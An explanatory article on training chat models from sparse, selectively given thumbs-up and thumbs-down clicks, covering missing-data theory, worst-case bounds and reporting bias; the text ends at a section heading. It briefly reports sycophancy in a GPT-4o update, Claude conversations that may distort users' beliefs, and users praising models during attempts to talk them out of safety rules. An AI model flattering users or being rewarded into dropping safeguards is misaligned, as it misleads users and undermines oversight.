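# Learning alignment from unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback when users rate selectively

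## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records

Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on a large language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Many of these systems show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath each response. Developers train later versions of the model on the clicks, hoping that it will behave more as people want. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a training signal in an update to GPT-4o. The company also looks at click totals when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users.

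Rating is voluntary, and most users don't rate most responses. Whether someone does depends partly on what they thought of the response and partly on what kind of response it was, so the developer gets a self-selected sample of ratings. Learning from such a sample is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in surveys, where some people don't answer.

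### Pairs and single verdicts

Most published work on training from human feedback uses paired comparisons, where a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes the usual arrangement, in which a company hires labelers through a vendor, gives them long written instructions, and receives their judgments in weekly batches. Some interfaces offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse", though developers often reduce the answer to a binary choice before training.

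A comparison gives only a relative judgment. As Lambert points out, the chosen response may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, assigns each response a hidden score, and the probability of preferring the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Anything that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, such as the difficulty of the prompt, doesn't affect that probability.

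A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is unpaired. It is an absolute verdict on a single *output*, which here always means one response to one prompt, shown to one user. Comparing two such verdicts therefore doesn't cancel out differences between the prompts or the users. If a recipe gets a thumbs-up and a tax answer gets a thumbs-down, the difference may come from the quality of the responses, the difficulty of the questions, or how demanding the two users are.

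Developers still want unpaired feedback, mostly because it costs so little. Lambert puts a smaller contract for paired data at around $500,000 and warns that buyers may never use much of what they paid for, whereas clicks are a by-product of running the service. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) call binary verdicts more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Clicks also come from the system's own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Finally, clicks rate the deployed model's own responses, and Lambert considers feedback on responses from the model itself, or from a closely related one, particularly important for training it.

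### From feedback to behavior

Developers use feedback to change a language model in one of two ways. In the first, they train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number called the reward, which is meant to be high when people would judge the response good. The language model then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

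The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a language model trained to maximize its score will drift toward responses where the score is unreliable. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the language model as it stood before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and add that it preserves variety, since training without it tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

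Write x for the prompt, y for the response, R(x, y) for the reward, π₀ for the reference model and π for the model in training. The training seeks the π that maximizes

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of departure.

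This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one, so the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. If π\* is the distribution on the right, folding the reward into the logarithm inside the KL term turns the objective for each prompt into −β × KL(π, π\*) + β × log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers on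 language models largely rediscovered it.

For example, suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.6 and response B 0.4, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. B's probability rises to about 0.83 with β = 0.5, and above 0.9999 with β = 0.1. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels any amount added equally to the rewards of every response to a prompt. But if the reward model overrates only B, by 0.5, then at β = 0.5 the odds of B against A come out 2.7 times too high. So a bias in the feedback does harm to the extent that it differs between possible responses to the same prompt.

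The second route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

R(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

A developer can now apply any loss for fitting a reward model directly to the language model. With paired data, log Z(x), which is very hard to compute, is the same for both responses and cancels. With a single response it remains, so losses built for single verdicts, such as KTO and BCO, have to replace it with something else. Whether the developer fits a reward model or trains the language model directly, training treats the clicks as evidence about R and does not correct them.

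### Intention, approval and reporting

A thumbs-up depends on three separate things that don't always agree, so it doesn't necessarily show what the model should do.

*Intended behavior* is what the developer, or the user on informed reflection, wants the model to do. *Approval* is narrower. It is whether this user would call this output good, if asked and willing to answer. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a language model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A user who shares the misconception may well approve of a response that repeats it. Flattery can also win approval for a response the developer did not intend. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its statement on the April update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The interface can affect approval too. According to Lambert,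 users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

The third thing is the user's decision to report. A user can be delighted with an answer and close the window without rating it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from action for a related signal, whether users copy a response. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables, one for each, so a copy occurs only when both are "yes". In the paper's example, people copy good answers to factual questions into their notes, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Someone who treated every uncopied response as bad would conclude that the model is poor at conversation.

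Thumbs buttons are somewhat more informative than copying, because users can also report disapproval. Let q be the probability that the user approves of an output. The two *reporting rates* are r+, the probability that a user who approves clicks thumbs-up, and r-, the probability that a user who disapproves clicks thumbs-down. An output that receives no click is *silent*. Every output falls into one cell of the following table.

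| | Clicks | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | thumbs-up: q × r+ | q × (1 − r+) |
| User disapproves | thumbs-down: (1 − q) × r- | (1 − q) × (1 − r-) |

The developer sees the two cells on the left separately. The two on the right arrive mixed together, as silence.

Suppose 1,000 users each see one output, with an approval rate of q = 0.8 and click rates of r+ = 0.02 among users who approve and r- = 0.10 among those who disapprove. Then 16 of the 800 who approve click thumbs-up, and 20 of the 200 who disapprove click thumbs-down. The other 964 don't click, although 784 of them approve. Estimating approval from the clicks alone would give 44% instead of the true 80%.

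This example illustrates three more terms. The *reporting ratio*, r- divided by r+, is 5, so users are five times as likely to report disapproval as approval. The *class prior* is the share of all outputs that users approve of, including those they leave unrated, and here it is 0.8. The *class balance* is the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down examples in the training data, here 16 to 20. The last two are easy to confuse, and doing so amounts to assuming that the reporting ratio is 1.

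The values of q, r+ and r- can vary with the prompt and the response, and where that matters they appear as q(x, y), r+(x, y) and r-(x, y). *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses almost the same notation, with one set of values for each conversation topic.

### Why the verdicts are missing

When a user doesn't rate a response, the verdict is missing, and what a developer can do about it depends on why. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to be missing. Later literature settled on three cases: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). Introductions such as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credit all three to Rubin's article, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*,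 found that the article never mentions MCAR and instead uses a companion condition, "observed at random".

Data are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of being missing. This would happen if a chat developer picked one output in a thousand at random, asked its user for a verdict, and always got a reply. The other 999 verdicts would be missing for reasons unrelated to the outputs or the users. In the notation above, r+ and r- would be equal, and the same for all outputs.

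Data are *missing at random*, a confusing name for a weaker condition, when the chance of being missing may depend on what the analyst has recorded but, given that, does not depend on the missing value itself. Suppose a phone app hides the buttons in a menu while the website shows them openly. Phone users click less. If the log records the device, and if on each device satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, the verdicts are missing at random. Now r+ = r- = r within each device, though r differs between them, and the share of thumbs-ups among the clicks on one device is

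q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × r) = q.

The clicks then give the correct approval rate for each device. To get the overall rate, the developer only needs to weight the two rates by the number of outputs each device received, including unrated ones. Rubin showed that under this condition, a likelihood-based analysis can ignore the process that causes missing data, as long as the parameters of that process are distinct from the ones being studied.

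Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose two people ask for the same script on the same device and receive the same code. It runs for one, who leaves no rating, and crashes for the other, who clicks thumbs-down. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two cases beforehand, and only the second verdict reaches the developer. Here r+ and r- differ for the same prompt and response, so the calculation for the two devices no longer works. Morandi and Viswanathan place thumbs data in this class, arguing that dissatisfied users are more likely to click, and it is hard to see how voluntary clicks could belong in any other. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* lists two ways forward: find more data about the causes of the missingness, or repeat the analysis under several assumptions and see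 how much the answer changes.

In machine learning, an extreme version of this problem is called *positive-unlabeled learning*. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) defines it as training a classifier from some known positives and a pool of unlabeled cases. A log that kept thumbs-ups but discarded thumbs-downs would have this form, with satisfied and dissatisfied users mixed together in the unlabeled pool.

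### When clicks are not truthful

The table of approval and clicks has no cell for a user who approves and clicks thumbs-down. This reflects an assumption that people may stay silent, but those who click press the button that matches their opinion. Morandi and Viswanathan make the same assumption about their simulated users, who are biased in when they click but always press the right button. The assumption separates selective clicking from mistaken clicking, and it is probably close to true for most outputs.

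Accidental clicks do the most damage where one verdict is rare. Suppose 99% of users approve of a kind of output, the reporting rates stay at 2% for satisfied users and 10% for dissatisfied ones, and one click in twenty lands on the wrong button. Out of 100,000 such outputs, 1,980 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied users click. Ninety-nine of the satisfied users hit thumbs-down by accident and 95 of the dissatisfied users hit it on purpose, so more than half of the thumbs-downs are false. A developer who reviewed them to find the model's rare failures would spend much of the time on good responses.

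Malicious clicks are a different danger because they can be frequent and concentrated. Han and colleagues describe user feedback in production as "occasionally adversarial". When feedback is sparse, malicious clicks can easily outnumber honest ones. In the invented log above, 1,000 outputs drew 36 honest clicks, and one person with a script and forty accounts could produce more than that. Such clicks carry no information about approval, and estimating r+ and r- more carefully does not correct for them. The developer has to find and remove them first by looking at accounts and timing.

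## Inspecting the log: who clicks, and on what

Before training on clicks, a developer needs to know how they came about. The log shows how often people click, on which outputs, and how few users account for most of the clicks, though not which of the users who stayed silent approved. These counts are easy to compute, and they can rule out some of the simpler assumptions that a later correction might rely on.

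### Three counts for every group

An output counts as silent only if its user could have rated it. This excludes answers sent to outside programs through an interface without buttons and answers that the user cut off halfway. Counting them makes reporting look rarer than it is. The developer also has to check what a click refers to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude and note that these apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-down after ten answers may concern any of them.

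The developer then splits the log into groups, counts thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and silent outputs in each, and computes two ratios:

click rate = q × r+ + (1 − q) × r-

thumbs-up share = q × r+ / click rate.

Here are two invented topics, each with 10,000 outputs and the reporting rates from the earlier example, r+ = 2% and r- = 10%.

| Topic | Approval (hidden) | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Silent | Click rate | Thumbs-up share |
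|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 90% | 180 | 100 | 9,720 | 2.8% | 64% |
| Taxes | 60% | 120 | 400 | 9,480 | 5.2% | 23% |

People click almost twice as often on tax answers, although their reporting habits are identical. A difference in click rates between topics therefore doesn't prove that reporting differs. But quality alone can explain only a limited difference. If r+ and r- are the same everywhere, every topic's click rate lies between them, here between 2% and 10%, so the highest can be at most five times the lowest. Morandi and Viswanathan use the ratio of highest to lowest to measure selection bias, and cite values from 10 to 30 for production systems. With constant reporting rates, a value of 30 would require one group of users, satisfied or dissatisfied, to be at least 30 times as likely to click as the other. More plausibly, reporting rates vary by topic. The topic table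 can thus show that a single pair of reporting rates doesn't fit the log, but not which topics have the worse outputs, since a low thumbs-up share may come from bad answers or from users who are quick to complain.

Small groups make the ratio unreliable. At a click rate of 0.6%, a topic with 1,000 outputs yields about six clicks, and three thumbs-ups out of six are compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 88%. Across many such topics, the highest and lowest ratios will be far apart by chance. Morandi and Viswanathan form topics automatically by grouping prompts with similar meanings. In their test on public data, about half the prompts fitted no group and dropped out. When inspecting a log, it is better to keep these prompts in a row of their own, because unusual requests may well be where a model fails.

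### Users, turns, lengths and versions

A table of clicks per user shows how many people produced the feedback. Suppose 500 users click once each and ten users click 50 times each, so ten people supply half of the 1,000 clicks. A rough estimate of the effective number of users is the square of the total clicks divided by the sum of each user's squared count, which here is 1,000,000 / 25,500, or about 39. If each heavy rater gave only thumbs-up or only thumbs-down, the thumbs-up share would be only as precise as one computed from 39 independent users. Recomputing the share with each user weighted equally shows whether the heavy raters are pulling it up or down. Neither share includes users who never click.

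*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, an assistant built into Google's internal programming tool. The sample was 372 developers, chosen at random from those who had made more than ten requests. They produced about 36,000 turns and clicked a thumb on about 200 of them, or 0.6%, so at least 170 or so of these regular users left no rating at all. The clicks were also clustered in about 120 of the 6,300 conversations, whereas 200 clicks scattered at random would nearly all have landed in different ones. Treating each click as an independent observation would therefore overstate how much evidence the clicks provide.

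The effect of position in the conversation is harder to interpret, because people leave once they have what they wanted. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative written comments lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. Outputs at the eighth turn therefore come disproportionately from conversations that were going badly, so the thumbs-up share can fall with position even if the model doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on. One check is to compare the thumbs-up share at the second turn between conversations that ended soon afterwards and those that continued. If the share was already lower in the longer conversations, at least part of the decline comes from which users stayed.

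The effect of response length on ratings is similarly hard to isolate. Long and short answers go to different questions, and users who stop reading partway may not rate the answer. Comparing answers to the same popular prompt rules out differences in topic, since the same model gives many users answers of different lengths. If longer answers still have a higher thumbs-up share, users may prefer them, or the users who prefer them may be more likely to rate.

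The most useful data for comparing model versions come from a period when two versions ran at the same time and users were randomly assigned to one of them. The two groups of users are then comparable, though the thumbs-up share can still exaggerate a change in approval. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, raising approval from 80% to 90% moves the share from 44% to 64%. Comparing versions from different months is riskier. Sharma and colleagues studied rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found a growing proportion in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They could not attribute the rise to new models, partly because the people leaving feedback may have changed. As models improve, users also have fewer basic failures to report, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings even if they are no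 more common in ordinary use.

### How often people click, and in which direction

Few companies publish click rates. Besides the 0.6% for Cider Chat, Meta has a figure of roughly 0.1% for Love reactions, a related signal. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite click rates of 0.5% to 5% in production, and one deployment where estimated quality was 34% from clicks alone and 83% after correction. They take these numbers from a defensive publication, a document that puts an invention on record so that nobody else can patent it. It covers the same correction method as their paper, so the numbers are best read as a company's claim about its own system. The 83% is described as "recovered" quality, and the paper leaves confirmation on a labeled production system to future work.

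Most ratings in that deployment are negative, and Morandi and Viswanathan assume that this is typical. But 79.8% of the 563,612 Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues sampled were thumbs-ups. Dissatisfied Claude users may still be more likely to click, but far outnumbered by satisfied ones. If disapproval were five times as likely to be reported as approval, a thumbs-up share of 79.8% would correspond to an approval rate of 95%. If it were half as likely, the approval rate would be 66%. A developer therefore can't infer the approval rate or the reporting ratio from the share of thumbs-ups alone, and can't assume that another company's ratio applies to its own product.

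Written replies vary just as much. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, giving a signal in roughly 13 times as many turns as the thumbs did. They suggest that complaints are more common than praise because a complaint can get the user a better answer, while praise often gets nothing. The classifier labeled pasted error messages as anger until the researchers separated them from the developer's own words. Among the 32 turns that had both a thumb and a non-neutral message, the two tended to agree.

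ChatGPT's users appear to respond more positively. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, also used an automatic classifier to judge satisfaction. By mid-2025, the classifier labeled more than four times as many interactions good as bad, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The two products differ in their users, tasks and classifiers, any of which could account for the reversal.

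The ChatGPT paper also compared the classifier with direct user feedback. In a passage that National Review quotes, the researchers report that "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, scored higher than other messages on both measures. This agreement is some evidence that the difference is real. But the measures would also agree if people who ask for advice were readier to express satisfaction in general, so the agreement doesn't show how much better those answers were.

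### Feedback in the user's next message

Since so many users never click, developers may hope to learn from what they write instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this kind of feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that people visit to compare models.

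The researchers sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out. In 109 conversations they labeled by hand, praise was rare and complaints became more frequent as conversations went on. In the LMSYS sample, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. The WildChat figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

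These rates are probably too high for chat in general. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection assembled around examples of feedback, and every WildChat conversation in the sample had at least two user messages. The rates also depend on how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count a request for labels on a chart as a complaint about the first version, although it may just be the next step of the job. *Feedback by Design* (2026) also uses a broad definition, counting any later message that evaluates, corrects or guides the system in order to shape its next output.

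Users sometimes praise bad behavior. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each of two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. They scored the prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise had the lowest average score, 0.18 against 0.31 for random ones. Many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the users praised it to encourage it to go on. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, 0.33 against 0.31, so rewarding every praised answer would reinforce different behavior in the two datasets.

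The researchers then tested whether such feedback improves a model. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in four ways. The first used KTO, a training method for unpaired feedback, to encourage praised answers and discourage criticized ones. For the other three, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. It answered random prompts for the second method, prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints for the third, and those same prompts with the complaint included for the fourth. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short test questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

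| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticized prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

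KTO barely changed Vicuna, and it helped Mistral less than training on answers to random prompts did. Using the content of complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores but did worse on WildBench than ignoring the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows those requests less closely.

Labeling errors may explain part of the weak KTO result. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in thousands of conversations, but it caught only 36% of the feedback that people had marked in the densely labeled sample. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. Written replies capture feedback from more users than thumbs do, but they introduce classification errors, and users still choose whether to write them.

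### Where researchers measured selection directly

None of these logs shows what users thought of the outputs they did not choose to rate, but researchers have collected such data for music. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) studied listeners of Yahoo!'s internet radio service, who could choose which songs to rate. They asked 5,400 of these listeners to rate ten songs each, picked at random from a set of 1,000. Low ratings were far more common for the random songs than for the ones listeners had chosen to rate, so estimates of the average opinion of a song based on the voluntary ratings would have been much too high.

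Reviews also show a surplus of extreme opinions. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) examined Tripadvisor ratings of 57 hotels and found three distributions. Some hotels had more ratings at each step up the scale. Others had a J-shaped distribution, with many one-star and five-star ratings, which the paper attributes to self-selection. A third group had more ratings in the middle, closer to what researchers see in the laboratory. The J shape alone is weaker evidence of self-selection than the Yahoo! experiment, since a hotel that people either love or hate would get extreme ratings even if every guest replied.

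If chat users rate the way hotel guests do, most clicks come from people who are delighted or annoyed, and the many users with milder reactions rarely click. This pattern would be visible in five-star ratings but not in thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because a mildly pleased user and a delighted one would both click thumbs-up.

The size and direction of the Yahoo! gap don't carry over to chat feedback. Radio listeners can seek out music they already like, so their ratings reflect what they chose to hear as well as what they chose to rate. Chat users choose the prompt but see the output only after asking, so they have less control over what they get. They still have some, because people who have learned that a model is bad at arithmetic stop asking it to do any. Asking users to rate randomly chosen outputs would correct for who clicks, but it would still leave out the tasks they had stopped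 giving the model.

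## What clicks and silence can determine by themselves

Marlin and colleagues could measure how far voluntary song ratings were from general opinion only because they collected a second set of ratings. A developer with only a click log cannot make this comparison. Some algebra shows how little the developer can infer about approval from the log, and what a classifier trained on it will learn instead.

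### Two numbers for three unknowns

Take any kind of output, such as answers to tax questions, or simply every output in the log. Let a be the share of these outputs that received a thumbs-up and b the share that received a thumbs-down, counting silent outputs in the total. Apart from chance variation,

a = q × r+

b = (1 − q) × r-.

The developer wants to find q but knows only a and b. Since r+ and r- are also unknown, there are three unknowns, and two equations aren't enough to determine them. Silence adds no further information because its share is 1 − a − b, which follows from the other two. Morandi and Viswanathan state this result for each topic in a log, where infinitely many combinations of approval and reporting rates produce the same counts.

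Dividing the first equation by the second shows what is missing:

q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × (r- / r+).

The left side is the odds of approval. From the log we can compute a/b, the number of thumbs-ups per thumbs-down, but not the other factor, the reporting ratio.

Suppose that, of 100,000 logged outputs, 400 received a thumbs-up, 800 received a thumbs-down and 98,800 received no click. Each row of this table reproduces those counts, apart from rounding.

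| Approval q | r+ | r- | Reporting ratio | Silent outputs that users approve of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 19,600 |
| 33% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 | 32,933 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 8 | 79,600 |
| 95% | 0.42% | 16% | 38 | 94,600 |

The product may be poor, with satisfied users twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, or it may be excellent, with one in six dissatisfied users complaining and almost everyone else staying silent. In statistics, a quantity is *identified* when the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value. Because both cases fit the data, q is not identified here.

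The log alone can't determine the reporting ratio. Morandi and Viswanathan describe an operator whose dashboard shows thumbs-ups on 5% of outputs and thumbs-downs on 10%, and they suggest 10/5 = 2 as a first guess at the ratio. By the equation above, that guess is right only if approval is 50%. They calculate that for approval between 30% and 70%, the true ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.7, and they argue that their method allows enough uncertainty around the guess to absorb the difference. That may be so, but the 50% approval rate is still an assumption that the operator didn't get from the dashboard.

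### The widest range that fits

Not every value of q fits the log. Since r+ can't exceed 1, a can't exceed q, and since r- can't exceed 1, b can't exceed 1 − q. Therefore

a ≤ q ≤ 1 − b.

Approval is at the lower end if every silent user disapproves and at the upper end if they all approve. Any q in between also fits the data, because a/q and b/(1 − q) are then possible values for r+ and r-. Without another assumption, no valid interval can be shorter. In the example log, approval lies between 0.4% and 99.2%.

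These are the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski derived in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates them with one of his examples. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to learn who has found a home, but can locate only some of them. The share with a home is lowest if everyone they couldn't find is still homeless, and highest if everyone they couldn't find is housed. The width of the interval between these bounds equals the share of missing answers. In a click log, that is the share of outputs without a click, so the interval here is 98.8 percentage points wide.

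Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed this kind of caution for surveys in 1954. They suggested assessing surveys under the worst assumptions about people who didn't answer, but Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. If 80% of people answer a survey, the interval is 20 points wide, which may still support a decision. Cochran's objection is fair for thumbs data, because an interval from 0.4% to 99.2% is too wide to run a product on. The interval is still worth computing, because it shows that any narrower answer must come from an assumption.

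A finer rating scale wouldn't help. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the bounds for ratings with any number of levels. On a scale of one to five stars with 98.8% of ratings missing, the average rating could fall anywhere in a range 3.95 stars wide, when the full scale is only 4 stars wide.

### More of the same data

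Collecting a larger log of the same kind doesn't narrow the interval, because, as Manski notes, a larger sample brings in new missing values along with new observations. If the example log grew to ten million outputs and users kept the same rating habits, it would contain 40,000 thumbs-ups and 80,000 thumbs-downs. If the clicks are independent, the margin of error on the thumbs-up share of clicks, which is one third, would shrink from about 2.7 percentage points to 0.3. Approval across all outputs could still be anything from 0.4% to 99.2%.

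A higher click rate would narrow the interval because it reduces the share of outputs that users leave unrated. But narrowing it to 10 points would require users to rate 90% of outputs, and companies see click rates of a few percent or less.

Splitting the log into topics doesn't narrow the overall interval either. Each topic has its own a and b, and so its own bounds. Averaging those bounds, with each topic weighted by its number of outputs, gives back the original interval.

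The bounds can shrink if the developer assumes that approval is the same in several groups, because approval must then lie inside every group's interval. Manski illustrates this with three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The overlap is narrow because each doctor's interval excludes much of the scale. In a click log, every interval covers nearly the whole scale, so their overlap does too.

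We also can't tell from the log whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose the next version also produces 100,000 outputs and gets 500 thumbs-ups and 700 thumbs-downs, raising the thumbs-up share from 33% to 42%. If approval was 80% before, these counts fit an unchanged approval rate, with r+ up from 0.5% to 0.625% and r- down from 4% to 3.5%. They also fit a fall in approval to 75%, with r+ at 0.67% and r- at 2.8%. Randomly assigning users to the two versions doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the new version may change which outputs people choose to rate.

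### What an assumption adds

Since only the reporting ratio is missing, it is easy to calculate what an assumption about it would contribute. For the example log:

| Assumption about the reporting ratio | Possible approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% to 99.2% |
| At least 1 | 33% to 99.2% |
| Between 2 and 10 | 50% to 83% |
| Exactly 1 | 33% |
| Exactly 8 | 80% |

The second row requires only that dissatisfied users be at least as likely to click as satisfied ones. The thumbs-up share is then a lower bound on the approval rate. Even this mild assumption can fail if a product's satisfied users like to show their appreciation and its dissatisfied users leave without clicking.

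Manski calls the trade-off between the rows the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. The developer can reasonably choose any row if the reason for choosing it comes from outside the log, for example from a model of how people report or from verdicts on randomly chosen outputs.

### Why a good fit doesn't help

A developer can't choose among the statistical models in the first table by comparing how well they fit the log, because they all fit equally well. The simplest model has equal reporting rates, so verdicts are missing at random and the thumbs-up share equals approval, but the counts don't support it any more than the others. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) note in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that, in general, observed data can't verify that values are missing at random, because explanations in which they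 are not can produce the same observations.

Morikawa and colleagues study a condition that is weaker than missing at random but justifies many of the same analyses. The two conditions are equivalent when records differ only in whether one particular value is missing, as with a user's verdict, so the weaker condition does not help here.

Assuming a particular mathematical shape for the data may not settle the matter either. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) gives two models of an outcome that can be any positive number, which here could stand for a user's satisfaction. In one model, satisfaction averages 0.5 and happier users are more likely to respond. In the other, it averages 1 and happier users are less likely to respond. Both use an exponential distribution for satisfaction and a logistic curve for the chance of a response, yet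 they predict exactly the same responses. An analyst who knew both shapes still couldn't tell whether happier users were more or less likely to respond. With yes-or-no verdicts, the distribution has even less shape for the analyst to use.

Morandi and Viswanathan encountered this problem in a simulation. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had graded every response, counted grades of 7 out of 10 or more as approval, and hid the grades. They then simulated clicks, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. True approval was 62%. Three of their statistical models predicted the click counts of held-out topics about equally well, but estimated approval at 30%, 36% and 55%. The 55% estimate came from a model that had been given rough guesses about the reporting rates. The model that assumed equal reporting rates within each topic had the narrowest interval,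 from 33% to 40%. In 50 repetitions with new simulated clicks, that model's interval never contained the true value.

### What a classifier learns from clicks

Developers usually want more than an overall approval rate. They want a score for each response, and a natural way to get one is to train a classifier on the clicked outputs to tell thumbs-ups from thumbs-downs. Given enough data and flexibility, it learns the probability that a click on response y to prompt x is a thumbs-up. Call this s(x, y):

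s = q × r+ / (q × r+ + (1 − q) × r-).

The corresponding odds are simpler:

s / (1 − s) = [q / (1 − q)] × (r+ / r-).

The *log-odds* of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log-odds of s = log-odds of q + log(r+ / r-).

The classifier therefore learns the true log-odds of approval plus an extra term, the *reporting shift*. The shift is zero when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, and negative when dissatisfied users are more likely to click. In the example log, s is 1/3, so its log-odds are −0.69. If the reporting ratio is 8, the shift is −2.08, and the true log-odds are −0.69 − (−2.08) = 1.39, or 80% approval.

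*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives the same equation for data that an analyst has thinned out on purpose. When one class is very rare, as fraud is among payments, the analyst can save computing time by discarding most of the other class, training on what is left, and then subtracting the shift. This procedure comes from epidemiology, where researchers may examine equal numbers of sick and healthy people although few people in the population are sick. In both settings the correction is easy because the researchers chose the sampling rates or can look up how common the disease is. With thumbs data, users decide which responses to rate, and the developer doesn't know the sampling rates.

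The shift depends only on the ratio of r+ to r-. If people click ten times as often on coding answers as on poems, but that ratio is the same for both, the coding scores are no more biased than the poem scores. The classifier will probably be more accurate on coding because it gets more coding examples.

How much damage the shift does depends on whether it is constant, varies between prompts, or varies between responses to the same prompt.

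### A constant shift

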